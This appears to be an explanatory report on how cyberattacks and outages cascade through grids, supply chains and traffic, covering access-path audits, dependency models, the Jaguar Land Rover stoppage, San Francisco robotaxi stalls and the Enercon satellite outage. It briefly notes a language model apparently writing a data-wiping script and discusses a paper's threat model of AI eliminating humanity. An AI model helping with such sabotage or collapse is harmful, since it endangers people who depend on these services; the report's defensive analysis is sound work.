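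The scenario is hypothetical, and the review doesn't estimate how often it might happen. The known attacks in Poland and France relied on much simpler weaknesses. The clearest sign of AI use in those attacks is a data-wiping script found at the Polish manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it. Operators whose controllers still have factory passwords should change them before addressing the risk of altered documents.

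Still, AI suppliers belong on the list of access paths. An assistant that only gives advice is harder to assess than an account that gives commands, because its reach depends on how often people follow the advice. A cautious operator can assume that staff always follow it, and count everything they could switch as within the assistant's reach. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI system may do and connect to, and requiring human approval for certain steps.

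### Counting the capacity behind each path

In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*, John Harmon of the software company Elastic recommends starting with a list of what is connected, who can reach it and what happens if it fails. For each path an intruder could take, the operator then adds up the capacity of every machine the intruder could command or disable. Sites that share a password count as one path, as do all reachable machines with the same known flaw.

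The example is again the island grid with 10,000 MW of demand and 600 MW of fast reserve. Its 4,000 MW of solar is now split into 1,800 MW on rooftops and 2,200 MW in 44 farms of 50 MW each. Three makers supplied the inverters. All the farms are on one private mobile network, and one maintenance firm uses a single account for 18 of them.

| Access path | Solar it reaches directly | Solar it reaches if farms can contact each other |
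|---|---|---|
| Maker A's update service | 1,800 MW | 3,500 MW |
| Maker B's update service | 1,500 MW | 2,700 MW |
| Maker C's update service | 700 MW | 2,200 MW |
| Maintenance firm's account | 900 MW | 2,200 MW |
| One farm's own login | 50 MW | 2,200 MW |
| One rooftop owner's login | 0.005 MW | 0.005 MW |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some farms several times. The right-hand column is a worst case, in which an intruder at one farm manages to take over all the others. The intrusion at the Polish heating plant shows that the first step is possible, but the intruders spent a week exploring and failed to get into some of the equipment they tried.

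The reach of the farm login changes most between the columns. By itself, the login gives access to 50 MW, which the grid can easily replace. If the network behind it is open, the same login gives access to capacity equal to almost four times the grid's reserve. An audit that assessed each site separately would have rated all 44 farms as minor risks.

The reach of an intrusion should be measured in megawatts for a grid, in stores or the value of chilled stock for a supermarket chain, and in container moves per day for a port. For a grid, the megawatts an intruder could reach are a minimum estimate of the loss, because a sudden loss can cause other equipment to disconnect automatically.

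### Reducing what each path can reach

Separating the sites comes first on the island because it is cheap and reduces what an intruder could reach in five of the six rows. CERT Polska recommends blocking direct contact between devices on a private mobile network unless they need it, and treating a network managed by someone else as no safer than the internet. Each site should then accept only the connections it needs. The Polish grid operators had already required a narrow type of link for control signals, which made it harder for an intruder at a farm to get into the operators' systems. But they had set no rules for administrative access to the router that carried those signals, and the intruders used that access.

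With the farms separated, the left-hand column applies, and four paths still exceed the reserve. The engineer could cap each path at 300 MW, half the reserve, leaving the other half to cover an ordinary breakdown on the same day. The maintenance firm can meet the cap by using three accounts, each covering six farms. The accounts have to be separate in practice, because an intruder who gets a technician's laptop with all three passwords stored on it can still reach 900 MW.

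DNV proposes a similar limit for Europe, under which only controllers based in the EU or a country with comparable safeguards could remotely control more than a critical amount of capacity. The limit would cover software updates as well as direct commands, which closes an obvious loophole. But because it depends on where the controller is based, one intruder could still reach far more than 3 GW through a European company, so a cap on the island would have to apply to every maker.

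The three makers can't easily split their update services into pieces that each cover 300 MW, so each inverter needs the same kind of limit as the home batteries. Its output could then change by no more than 10% of capacity a minute, and the limit would be set on a controller that the maker can't update. An intruder in maker A's service could then remove 180 MW in the first minute instead of 1,800 MW at once. Fitting such a controller to every old rooftop system would be expensive, so the island might start with the farms.

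American agencies give similar advice for refrigeration. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) reports that they tell operators to set limits on the devices downstream of the controller, so that temperatures stay within a safe range, and to have an alarm for any deviation. With limits that couldn't be changed over the network, the French intruders could have changed the controller's settings without heating the food.

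Some commands, such as replacing a controller's software, changing its protection settings or shutting down many machines at once, are dangerous enough to need approval from a person on site. This works well in a staffed heating plant, but at an unmanned substation someone has to drive through the snow to give approval, and on-site approval is too slow if the grid operator needs solar output cut within seconds. The island could let its control room reduce output remotely within the limits above and still require local approval for changes to software and protection settings. Urgent security fixes would need faster approval, through either more site visits or a second control room that can approve them.

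The person who approves also needs information that the intruder can't alter. The American agencies warn that attackers may hide the current temperature from staff, and a manager who sees only a falsified screen could approve a harmful action. A cheap thermometer with its own alarm and no network connection would give that manager a second reading.

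## Modelling how a failure spreads to other services

A count of the megawatts or shops that an intruder could reach leaves out the effects on other services. If the island lost more solar power than its reserve could replace, phone masts would run down their batteries, and water pumps and the port's cranes would stop. Some of these failures would slow repairs to the grid, because repair crews need phones and fuel.

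Analysts mostly use three kinds of model to estimate how far such a cascade spreads. Network models represent services as linked points and are good for finding whether damage stays local or breaks up the whole network. Economic models follow lost output from sector to sector and give a rough estimate of the loss. Traffic models place stopped vehicles on a street map to find how many would block a city.

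### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and each computer needs one particular station for its electricity. The links within each network are random. Buldyrev and colleagues remove a share of the stations, along with the computers that depend on them. After that, a node keeps working only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected piece of its own network.

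Suppose nodes have four links on average and 30% of the stations fail. This cuts some surviving stations off from the main piece of their network, leaving 65% of all stations working. The computers that relied on the cut-off stations stop too, which strands other computers and leaves 59% of them all working. The losses shrink with each round, and the cascade ends with 56% of both networks working.

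A single random network with an average of k links per node falls apart when fewer than 1/k of its nodes remain. For the dependent pair, the limit is 2.4554/k. With four links, a single network therefore holds together until 75% of its nodes are gone, and the pair only until about 39% are gone. The equations also give the share that still works along the way:

| Nodes removed at random | Still working, one network alone | Still working, dependent pair |
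|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |
| 60% | 26% | None |
| 75% | None | None |

The single network fails gradually, so its operator would have warning. The pair still has more than a third of its nodes working at 38% but none at 39%. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) links this abrupt collapse to failures passing back and forth between the networks.

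Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, are known to help a single network survive random damage. In the model, however, a pair of dependent networks with large hubs collapses sooner than a pair with the same average number of links spread more evenly, because a hub in one network may rely on a poorly linked node in the other that is easy to cut off.

Few engineers would build infrastructure the way this model assumes, since control computers normally have batteries and a section of grid with its own generator can sometimes run alone. The 39% threshold is exact only for infinitely large networks, and one with a few thousand nodes may collapse slightly earlier or later. The bigger omission is any benefit from the links between the two networks. In this model, a computer's failure can bring down its station but a working computer can never save it, so the safest design is always to have no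 links.

### When connections help

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) links a 2,383-node model of the Polish transmission grid to a communication network of the same size and nearly the same layout. Once every simulated minute, a control centre uses the links to read the state of the grid and cut supply or demand wherever that would relieve an overloaded line.

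This model also represents power flow more realistically than a simple contagion model, in which a failure spreads to neighbouring nodes. When a line fails in a grid, its load shifts to parallel lines, and the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away.

Korkali and colleagues disabled 5% of the nodes at random and measured how much of the demand the grid could still serve. They varied the share of nodes with a communication link from none to all, and repeated the experiment under three assumptions about which components fail together.

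| Assumption | Effect of adding links |
|---|---|
| Communication equipment has reliable batteries and survives power cuts | Less vulnerable |
| Communication equipment fails more often where the power cut is worse | Less vulnerable |
| As in the row above, and generators and customers at a node also drop out when its communication equipment fails | More vulnerable |

The grid did best with every node linked under the first two assumptions, but with no nodes linked when Korkali and colleagues applied Buldyrev's rules to the same data.

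The disagreement depends on what a machine does when its link fails. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after intruders destroyed their communications in December 2025, so the link was mostly a benefit to them. The invented port's driverless vehicles stop as soon as mobile network A fails, so they belong in the bottom row. An operator can check how each fleet responds to a lost link without running a simulation.

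The more physical model leaves out reactive power, a simplification that Korkali and colleagues call "not a particularly good assumption", so it could not have reproduced the voltage cascade behind the Iberian blackout. They also warn that their simplified physics gets less accurate as the cascade grows. In the model, all failures are random and the control centre always sends helpful commands. An intruder in the control centre could send harmful commands to every linked node, so the extra links that help in the model would instead extend the intruder's reach.

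*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that adding a few links between two power grids reduced the chance of a large cascade in one grid by 70%, because the neighbour could take up extra load. Adding many links raised the chance again. Korkali and colleagues instead found that designs did best with either every link or none. They recommend keeping the links and putting batteries at both ends.

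### Lost output across an economy

Network models count nodes, and a finance ministry usually wants to know how much output will be lost and where. Yacov Haimes and his colleagues developed a method for this in the early 2000s from Wassily Leontief's tables of what each industry buys from the others. The whole model is one equation:

q = Aq + c.

Here q lists the share of normal function each sector loses in the end, c lists the share each loses directly, and A is a table of how strongly each sector depends on the others. An entry of 0.5 in A means a sector loses half a percent of its function for every one percent its supplier loses.

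Suppose power depends on logistics by 0.1, because some stations need fuel deliveries. Logistics depends on power by 0.4, and manufacturing depends on logistics by 0.5 and on power by 0.2. A software fault then stops driverless trucks and port vehicles, and logistics loses 20% of its function.

Because of the 20% loss in logistics, power loses 0.1 × 20%, or 2%, and manufacturing loses 10%. The power loss reduces logistics by another 0.4 × 2%, bringing its total loss to 20.8%. Both losses affect manufacturing, which loses 0.5 × 20.8% plus 0.2 × 2.1%. The losses settle almost at once at 20.8% for logistics, 2.1% for power and 10.8% for manufacturing.

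Feedback between power and logistics has little effect here, multiplying the logistics loss by only 1/(1 − 0.1 × 0.4), or 1.04. If each depended on the other by 0.5, the 20% shock would grow to 27%. The factories lose much more than the power stations, and the model is useful for comparing ways of protecting them. If they held enough spare parts to cut their dependence on logistics from 0.5 to 0.3, their loss would fall from 10.8% to 6.7%. Getting a quarter of the stopped trucks moving again would instead cut their loss to 8.1%, and also reduce losses in the other two sectors.

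The equation is linear, so it fails for large shocks. If logistics stopped completely, it would give logistics a final loss of 104%, which is impossible. The equation also leaves out time. A factory with a week's parts loses nothing in a two-day stoppage, whatever values A contains. Once a factory runs out of an essential part, its output stops altogether rather than falling by 10.8%.

Analysts often derive A from payments between sectors, which understates dependence on cheap but essential parts. In October 2025 Honda halted production in Mexico for lack of chips from Nexperia, though chips are a small part of a car's price. The model is therefore best for a first estimate of a moderate disruption, in the period after stocks run out and before anyone has had time to change suppliers.

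### How many stalled cars would freeze a city

Neither model covers the damage done by cars that stop in the road and take up space other vehicles need. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if an attack disabled many cars at once.

They began by simulating a three-lane road on which cars followed one another and changed lanes according to standard traffic equations. After 100 seconds they stopped a random selection of cars in place. They repeated this with traffic ranging from very light to bumper to bumper, and with anywhere from none to all of the cars disabled. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the simulations. Whether it did depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre, and hardly at all on the number of other cars.

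The reason is geometric. The road closes when one disabled car in each lane happens to stop close enough to the one in the next lane that nothing can weave between them. Vivek and colleagues put that distance at 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. For a road of length L with ℓ lanes and n disabled cars in each lane, the probability of a complete blockage is

P = 1 − [1 − b^(ℓ−1)]^(n^ℓ), where b = (14/L)(2 − 14/L).

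The quantity b is the chance that two particular cars in neighbouring lanes stop near enough to each other to block both lanes. It is 2.8% on a one-kilometre road. With six disabled cars in each of two lanes, there are 36 pairs that could block the road, and P is about 64%. Adding a third lane, also with six disabled cars, lowers P to 15%, because three cars now have to stop close together. With 13 disabled cars in each lane, P is 99% for two lanes and 82% for three.

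Vivek and colleagues then closed streets at random on a map of Manhattan, each with the probability that the formula gave for its length and number of lanes. Below about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, only small pockets were cut off. At about 13, the map broke into separate pieces of similar size, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. Above 20, almost every street was blocked. Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 10% of what the streets can hold, or about 30% of the cars in medium traffic.

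Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, an attacker who disabled every car from one of these manufacturers at rush hour would have more than a 40% chance of breaking up the street network. Disabling every car from two of them would raise the chance to more than 95%. If the city's connected cars used 20 separate networks and an attacker got into only one, the chance would be under 10%.

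These results depend on the strong assumptions that every car of the chosen make is connected and vulnerable, and that each one stops dead in its lane rather than pulling over to the kerb. The model also leaves out tow trucks and drivers who push a disabled car aside or drive onto the pavement. The formula closely matched the simulations. It also matched recorded positions of real drivers when Vivek and colleagues treated a random selection of them as disabled. That confirms the geometry, but there has been no real attack against which to check the rest. New York has had at most about 30 simultaneous accidents, far below the threshold.

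Today's robotaxi fleets are also too small for this kind of collapse. Even 2,500 disabled cars left more than 95% of Manhattan's streets open in the model, and the fleet that stalled in San Francisco had at most 1,000. But far fewer cars can cause a local jam. In one random draw, 2,500 cars spread over Manhattan closed more than 70% of the roads just south of Central Park. The blockage formula also ignores ordinary queues, which form below the threshold. Robotaxis tend to gather where passengers are, so a model that scatters them evenly probably underestimates the chance of a local jam.

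### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) is a good test of such models because its shutdown affected thousands of other companies. Intruders got into JLR's computer network in late August 2025. JLR shut its systems down, and production stopped at its main British plants in Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton for about five weeks. On 8 October it announced a limited restart.

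The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated that the JLR cyber incident cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. In each week of full stoppage, JLR lost production of about 5,000 vehicles and £108 million in profit and fixed costs. Five such weeks come to £540 million, so most of the estimated loss comes from the slow restart, the suppliers, the dealers and the repair of the computer systems.

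The estimate is therefore sensitive to the date of full recovery, which the centre put in early January 2026. Evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack* reports that production was back to normal by mid-November. If so, and if output rose in a straight line as the centre assumed, JLR's own loss was roughly £400 million smaller than the centre estimated. But Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* quotes the chief executive, PB Balaji, as placing the return to normal in the first three months of 2026, which fits the centre's assumption better.

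Three chambers of commerce in the West Midlands surveyed firms about the damage to suppliers from the JLR cyber-attack. The 84 firms that replied employ nearly 30,000 people. More than three-quarters reported harm and 45% reported significant financial effects, according to Claims Journal (2025). The Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack* reports that 35% had cut hours or asked staff to stay at home, 17% were seeking bank finance and 14% were already making redundancies. Firms in trouble had more reason to reply, so these shares are probably too high for suppliers in general. Claims Journal also reports that some small suppliers told a parliamentary committee they had at most a week of cash left.

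The effect on the wider economy was small. According to ONS, the British statistics office, vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP. GDP fell by 0.1%, while services and construction both grew. New car registrations were the highest for any September since 2020. In October, ONS recorded a 1.1% rise in production.

None of the models would have predicted this pattern well. Buldyrev's rule stops every node whose partner has stopped, but many suppliers had other customers, and the government underwrote a £1.5 billion loan to help them. The economic equation does better if the table reflects that losses here ran from customers to suppliers, the reverse of the worked example. A firm that sells 60% of its output to one carmaker needs an entry of 0.6 for that carmaker, although the firm buys nothing from it. Even then, the equation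 can't show which week a firm runs out of cash.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre's own estimate has the same weakness. It leaves out the cost of a chain of bankruptcies because it assumes that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent.

### Machines or office systems

The evidence suggests that office systems, rather than the many robots in JLR's plants, caused the stoppage. The Cyber Monitoring Centre describes an attack on the company's internal IT, and London Business School's *the new cybersecurity imperative* describes a breach of office IT that then stopped factories. According to JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 25 September, the first functions to recover were invoicing, the parts logistics centre and the system for selling vehicles to dealers.

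It is unknown whether the intruders also reached the computers that run the production lines. The centre infers at least a serious risk of this from the decision to shut everything down, but considers major damage there unlikely because of the restart in early October. No published source divides the £1.9 billion between machines and offices. On this evidence, nearly all of it came from losing office systems and switching them off as a precaution, and little or none from robot failures.

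The JLR case is still relevant to autonomous machines. JLR's robots could have been in perfect order for the whole five weeks, but a robot that can weld any of several models needs to know which one comes next and whether the parts have arrived. An operator's table of shared inputs should therefore have a row for ordering, stock and payment systems, with the number of hours the machines can work without them.

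Caution also prolonged the stoppage. In *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026), Ashish Shrestha, then the company's security chief, says his team took its time to make sure the attackers could not strike again. *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (The Star, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that investigators had traced the breach to Russian hackers and that nobody had demanded a ransom. British authorities have not confirmed this.

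### How far real cascades have gone

In *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, a report for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020) found many hypothetical models of cascading failures but relatively few case studies. They chose eight real events that crossed from one sector to another.

Several of these failures spread through feedback loops that a simple chain of cause and effect would leave out. After Superstorm Sandy hit the United States in 2012, power cuts made it harder to pump out floodwater, and fuel shortages then hampered emergency vehicles and the repair of the power supply. After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, news of shortages at Heathrow airport set off panic buying at petrol stations. None of the models above includes this kind of public reaction.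 In the disruption at London's Victoria and London Bridge stations in 2019, backup systems did not engage, although no component had broken its own rules.

All of these events caused serious harm and then ended, as did the JLR stoppage and the Iberian blackout, which cut power to two whole countries for less than a day. Some recorded cascades spread very widely, while others lasted for months but stayed narrow.

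*When digital systems fail*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), calls a large and escalating failure of critical digital systems plausible and says that current arrangements are not designed for it. It recommends mapping the dependencies between sectors and keeping fallbacks that work without computers.

Even a failure on that scale would not by itself show that a society could not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the steps in such an argument. Something must fail, the failure must spread, attempts to stop it must fail, and the means of recovery must be permanently lost. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. The network models cover the spread and do not include repair crews, so a result in which every node stops does not show whether anyone could restart them.

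Past recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, though, because much of the help came from places the failure had not reached. Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France and Morocco, and JLR's suppliers had a government with money to lend. A fault that stopped machines in neighbouring countries at the same time would remove some of that help. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may serve both to prevent a disaster and to recover from it. Anyone arguing for permanent collapse would still have to explain why food, fuel and medicine would run out everywhere before any region could restart its services by hand.

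## Deciding what a machine does when it loses support

The models of spreading failure take each machine's response to a lost connection as given. An engineer usually chooses that response in advance, probably with a single machine in mind.

### Stop, move aside, carry on or ask

A machine that loses its position signal, its network or a clear reading of the scene ahead has four options.

| Response | What it requires | What happens when hundreds do it |
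|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Brakes | Lanes and junctions close, and tow trucks get stuck too |
| Move aside and stop | Working sensors and a free space | The free spaces run out |
| Continue alone at reduced speed | Software that can handle the scene without help | Any error in that software affects every machine |
| Ask a person and wait | A connection and a free person | Requests pile up and the machines stand still |

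Stopping is a sensible default for one car. A stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, other drivers can get round it, and someone can collect it within the hour. But two cars that stop near each other can block a two-lane street, as in the Manhattan simulations.

The formal name for a safe stop is a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the industry's scale of driving automation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith writes that he has spent four years asking for a minimum standard for what counts as one. A level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

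### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases the car sends a remote assistance agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction for the answer.

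In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars coped well for hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

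Waymo said in a blog post the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stoppages. The regulator defines a stoppage as a halt of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total also includes some halts caused by ordinary traffic.

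Several later accounts counted each stoppage as a separate car, although cars stopped just under twice on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, almost twice the actual number. More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, while SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports at least 63 retrievals.

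Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark traffic light, there would have been fewer than 23 stoppages per 100 crossings. So most crossings went smoothly, but the rest still caused serious trouble.

### What the stoppages did to emergency services

The city gives its side in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the fire, police and emergency departments. The filing documents three cases in which a stationary Waymo obstructed firefighters or an ambulance.

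- At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on its way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:43 p.m. a Waymo was blocking Grant Avenue completely while firefighters tried to reach a fire nearby. A dispatcher was still on hold to the company at 5:53.

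Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted the company himself. In a smaller incident of the same kind in June 2025, Waymo acted only after dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls and the mayor had texted the company.

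The agency found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. These numbers are probably too low, because staff were too busy to record everything. The agency also acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and that most of the extra emergency calls that day were unrelated to the cars.

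Waymo's account doesn't fit the first of the three cases well. The car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before requests to remote staff surged, so a queue for those staff can't easily explain it. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told supervisors that problems with the robotaxis began almost immediately. A fire scene, with its hoses, crews and closed lanes, is difficult for a driverless car even when the traffic lights work and remote staff are free.

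### Why the cars waited

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith listed three possibilities. The power cut might have taken down the phone networks, the cars might have rejected the advice they got, or the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage did hit cellular networks. But most of the stopped cars later drove on, so a general loss of contact is unlikely. Waymo itself attributes the stops to a backlog of requests.

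A rule for lost contact would not have solved that problem. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office, for its *Remote Back Seat Operators* investigation, that their cars are often designed to pull off the road if they can't reach remote staff in time. In San Francisco, the connection apparently worked but the answer came late, so the cars waited in the junction.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure (Fortune, 2025). He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo's managers told supervisors in March 2026 that they had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

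### Working out the queue

Companies could show how close they are to such a backlog by publishing how often their cars request help, but the seven that Markey's office asked all refused. The numbers below are therefore invented, except for the 70 agents, which was Waymo's worldwide figure in February 2026. A single city could not count on having all of them.

Suppose a blackout affects 1,000 cars, and each sends one request for every 6 minutes of driving. With 70 agents who spend S minutes on a request, the staff can answer at most 70/S requests a minute. Once they are all busy, each car gets an answer every 1,000 × S/70 minutes. Subtracting the 6 minutes of driving and the S minutes of help leaves the time spent waiting:

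W = 1,000 × S/70 − 6 − S.

| Agent's time per request | Wait for an agent | Cars driving | Cars not driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Almost none | 947 | 53 |
| 30 seconds | 39 seconds | 840 | 160 |
| 1 minute | 7 minutes | 420 | 580 |
| 2 minutes | 21 minutes | 210 | 790 |

The staff can keep up only if each request takes less than about 27 seconds. Beyond that, the wait grows quickly. Quadrupling the answer time from 30 seconds to 2 minutes makes the wait 32 times as long. Answers may well take longer in a blackout, since the agent has to look at pedestrians, police officers directing traffic and other stopped robotaxis before replying.

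With two-minute answers, the remedies differ a lot in what they achieve:

- Doubling the staff to 140 still leaves a wait of more than 6 minutes and 580 cars not driving.
- Cutting the requests to one for every 30 minutes of driving removes almost all of the wait with the original 70 agents.
- Taking 720 of the 1,000 cars off the street also clears the queue. It costs no service, because the staff can keep only about 210 cars driving in either case.

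The last result supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have stopped earlier. But a suspension does not take effect at once. If each of the 1,000 cars drives for half an hour through dark junctions to its depot, they send 5,000 requests on the way, and the agents need almost two and a half hours to answer them. It is better to park each car in the nearest legal space and fetch it later. Waymo says it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. Even so, the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

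The calculation treats every request as equally urgent, but some are more urgent than others. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and Smith points out that staff may have to free particular cars first. If twenty cars are waiting behind one, answering the twentieth car's request doesn't help until the cars ahead of it move. Smith doubts that the industry's systems for sorting such requests are good enough.

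### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and admits it had to adapt them to its current size. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and the company can mark a region as being in a blackout. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said cars that know about a regional outage don't need to request help at a dark light, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

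This remedy helps most in the worked example because it removes requests instead of adding people to answer them. It covers only dark traffic lights, though, and in a flood or an earthquake the cars would face situations for which nobody has written an exception.

City officials weren't satisfied. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency in California, and Jain replied that their location had made no difference. Jain is probably right about the location, because a signal takes only about a tenth of a second longer from the overseas centres than from the American ones, which hardly matters to a car that waits for minutes. Mahmood also demanded that Waymo be able to call up many more staff in an emergency, and that is harder to dismiss. The company told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for large incidents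 but gave no numbers.

Waymo also would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how the company refused in January to give even the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later. Without durations and locations, outsiders can't check whether the changes would have been enough.

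### The fireworks jam of July 2026

The next test came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. No traffic lights had failed. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that the event had advance planning and a geofence, a digital boundary that robotaxis are not supposed to cross. Dozens of Waymos still got stuck. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

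Waymo has confirmed that some of the cars stood in traffic so long that their batteries ran out, but not how many. A car with a flat battery can't use any of the four responses, and neither agents nor software can move it. Tow trucks had to get through the same jam, and some removals took three to four hours. Many people in the area also lost phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026) that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen agents can't free 100 cars at once even when the network works.

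The robotaxis also delayed each other. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Human drivers behind them took a while to realise that the line wasn't moving, then overtook the cars one at a time. Waiting was a reasonable response for each car in the line if its software classified the car in front as ordinary stopped traffic.

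Waymo's share of the blame for the jam is unclear. Uber emailed the city's supervisors to blame Waymo for blocking a few key roads, and reported that 66% of its own drivers in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, were doing 10 miles an hour or less at 9 p.m. SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) notes that the two companies compete, and that the number of cars, including ordinary rideshares, also contributed. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants rules that could ban Waymos during major events, but even he called them one part of a "stew of bad things".

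On 16 July the mayor asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of travel lanes and adapt their service during emergencies. For Fleet Week in October, the city took the simpler step of barring robotaxis from much of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days, while still allowing taxis and Uber cars, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. A ban avoids the need for the cars to stop safely in a crowd, but it works only for events scheduled in advance and would not have helped in December.

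Where a car stops can matter more than how many cars stop. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion in early 2026 partly because stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled that the objection fell outside that review, though staff had first asked Waymo for its procedures during disruptions. In November, KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reported that a Waymo had backed through the crossing gates at a trolley station and that the transit agency was still investigating why.

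### Turbines that kept turning

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled about 30,000 terminals on the KA-SAT satellite network across Europe. The German company Enercon could no longer remotely monitor or control 5,800 of its wind turbines, which were connected through those terminals. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) put their combined capacity at 11 GW.

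The turbines kept generating electricity. In a statement carried by the wind-industry site evwind, Enercon said they could regulate themselves in automatic mode and that only the link to its service staff had failed. Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on the grid because the network operators had other ways to communicate, according to Power Technology.

If the turbines had stopped on losing the link while running at more than 27% of their capacity, the lost output would have exceeded continental Europe's 3 GW of fast reserve. Technicians replaced damaged hardware or, at some wind farms, switched to a mobile network, as Modern Power Systems reported. Reconnecting just over 95% of the turbines took until 19 April, almost eight weeks after the link was lost, according to evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. A fleet that needed the link to run would have been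 idle for much of that time.

A turbine is easier to automate than a robotaxi. It stays in one place, its own sensors measure the wind and rotor speed, and it doesn't have to avoid pedestrians. If something breaks, it can shut down without getting in anyone's way. Turbines therefore offer only limited lessons for cars, but the comparison is useful for deciding what a communication link should be for. Enercon's turbines used theirs for supervision, while Waymo's cars used theirs to get permission when the software was unsure.

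Letting a machine keep running without support also has drawbacks. Service staff can't see a fault developing in a turbine they have lost contact with, and if it shuts itself down, it probably stays off until someone visits. If a turbine also lost the grid operator's signals, the operator could not tell it to reduce its output when there was too much power. The separate channels that reassured the German agency therefore helped make it safe to keep the turbines running.

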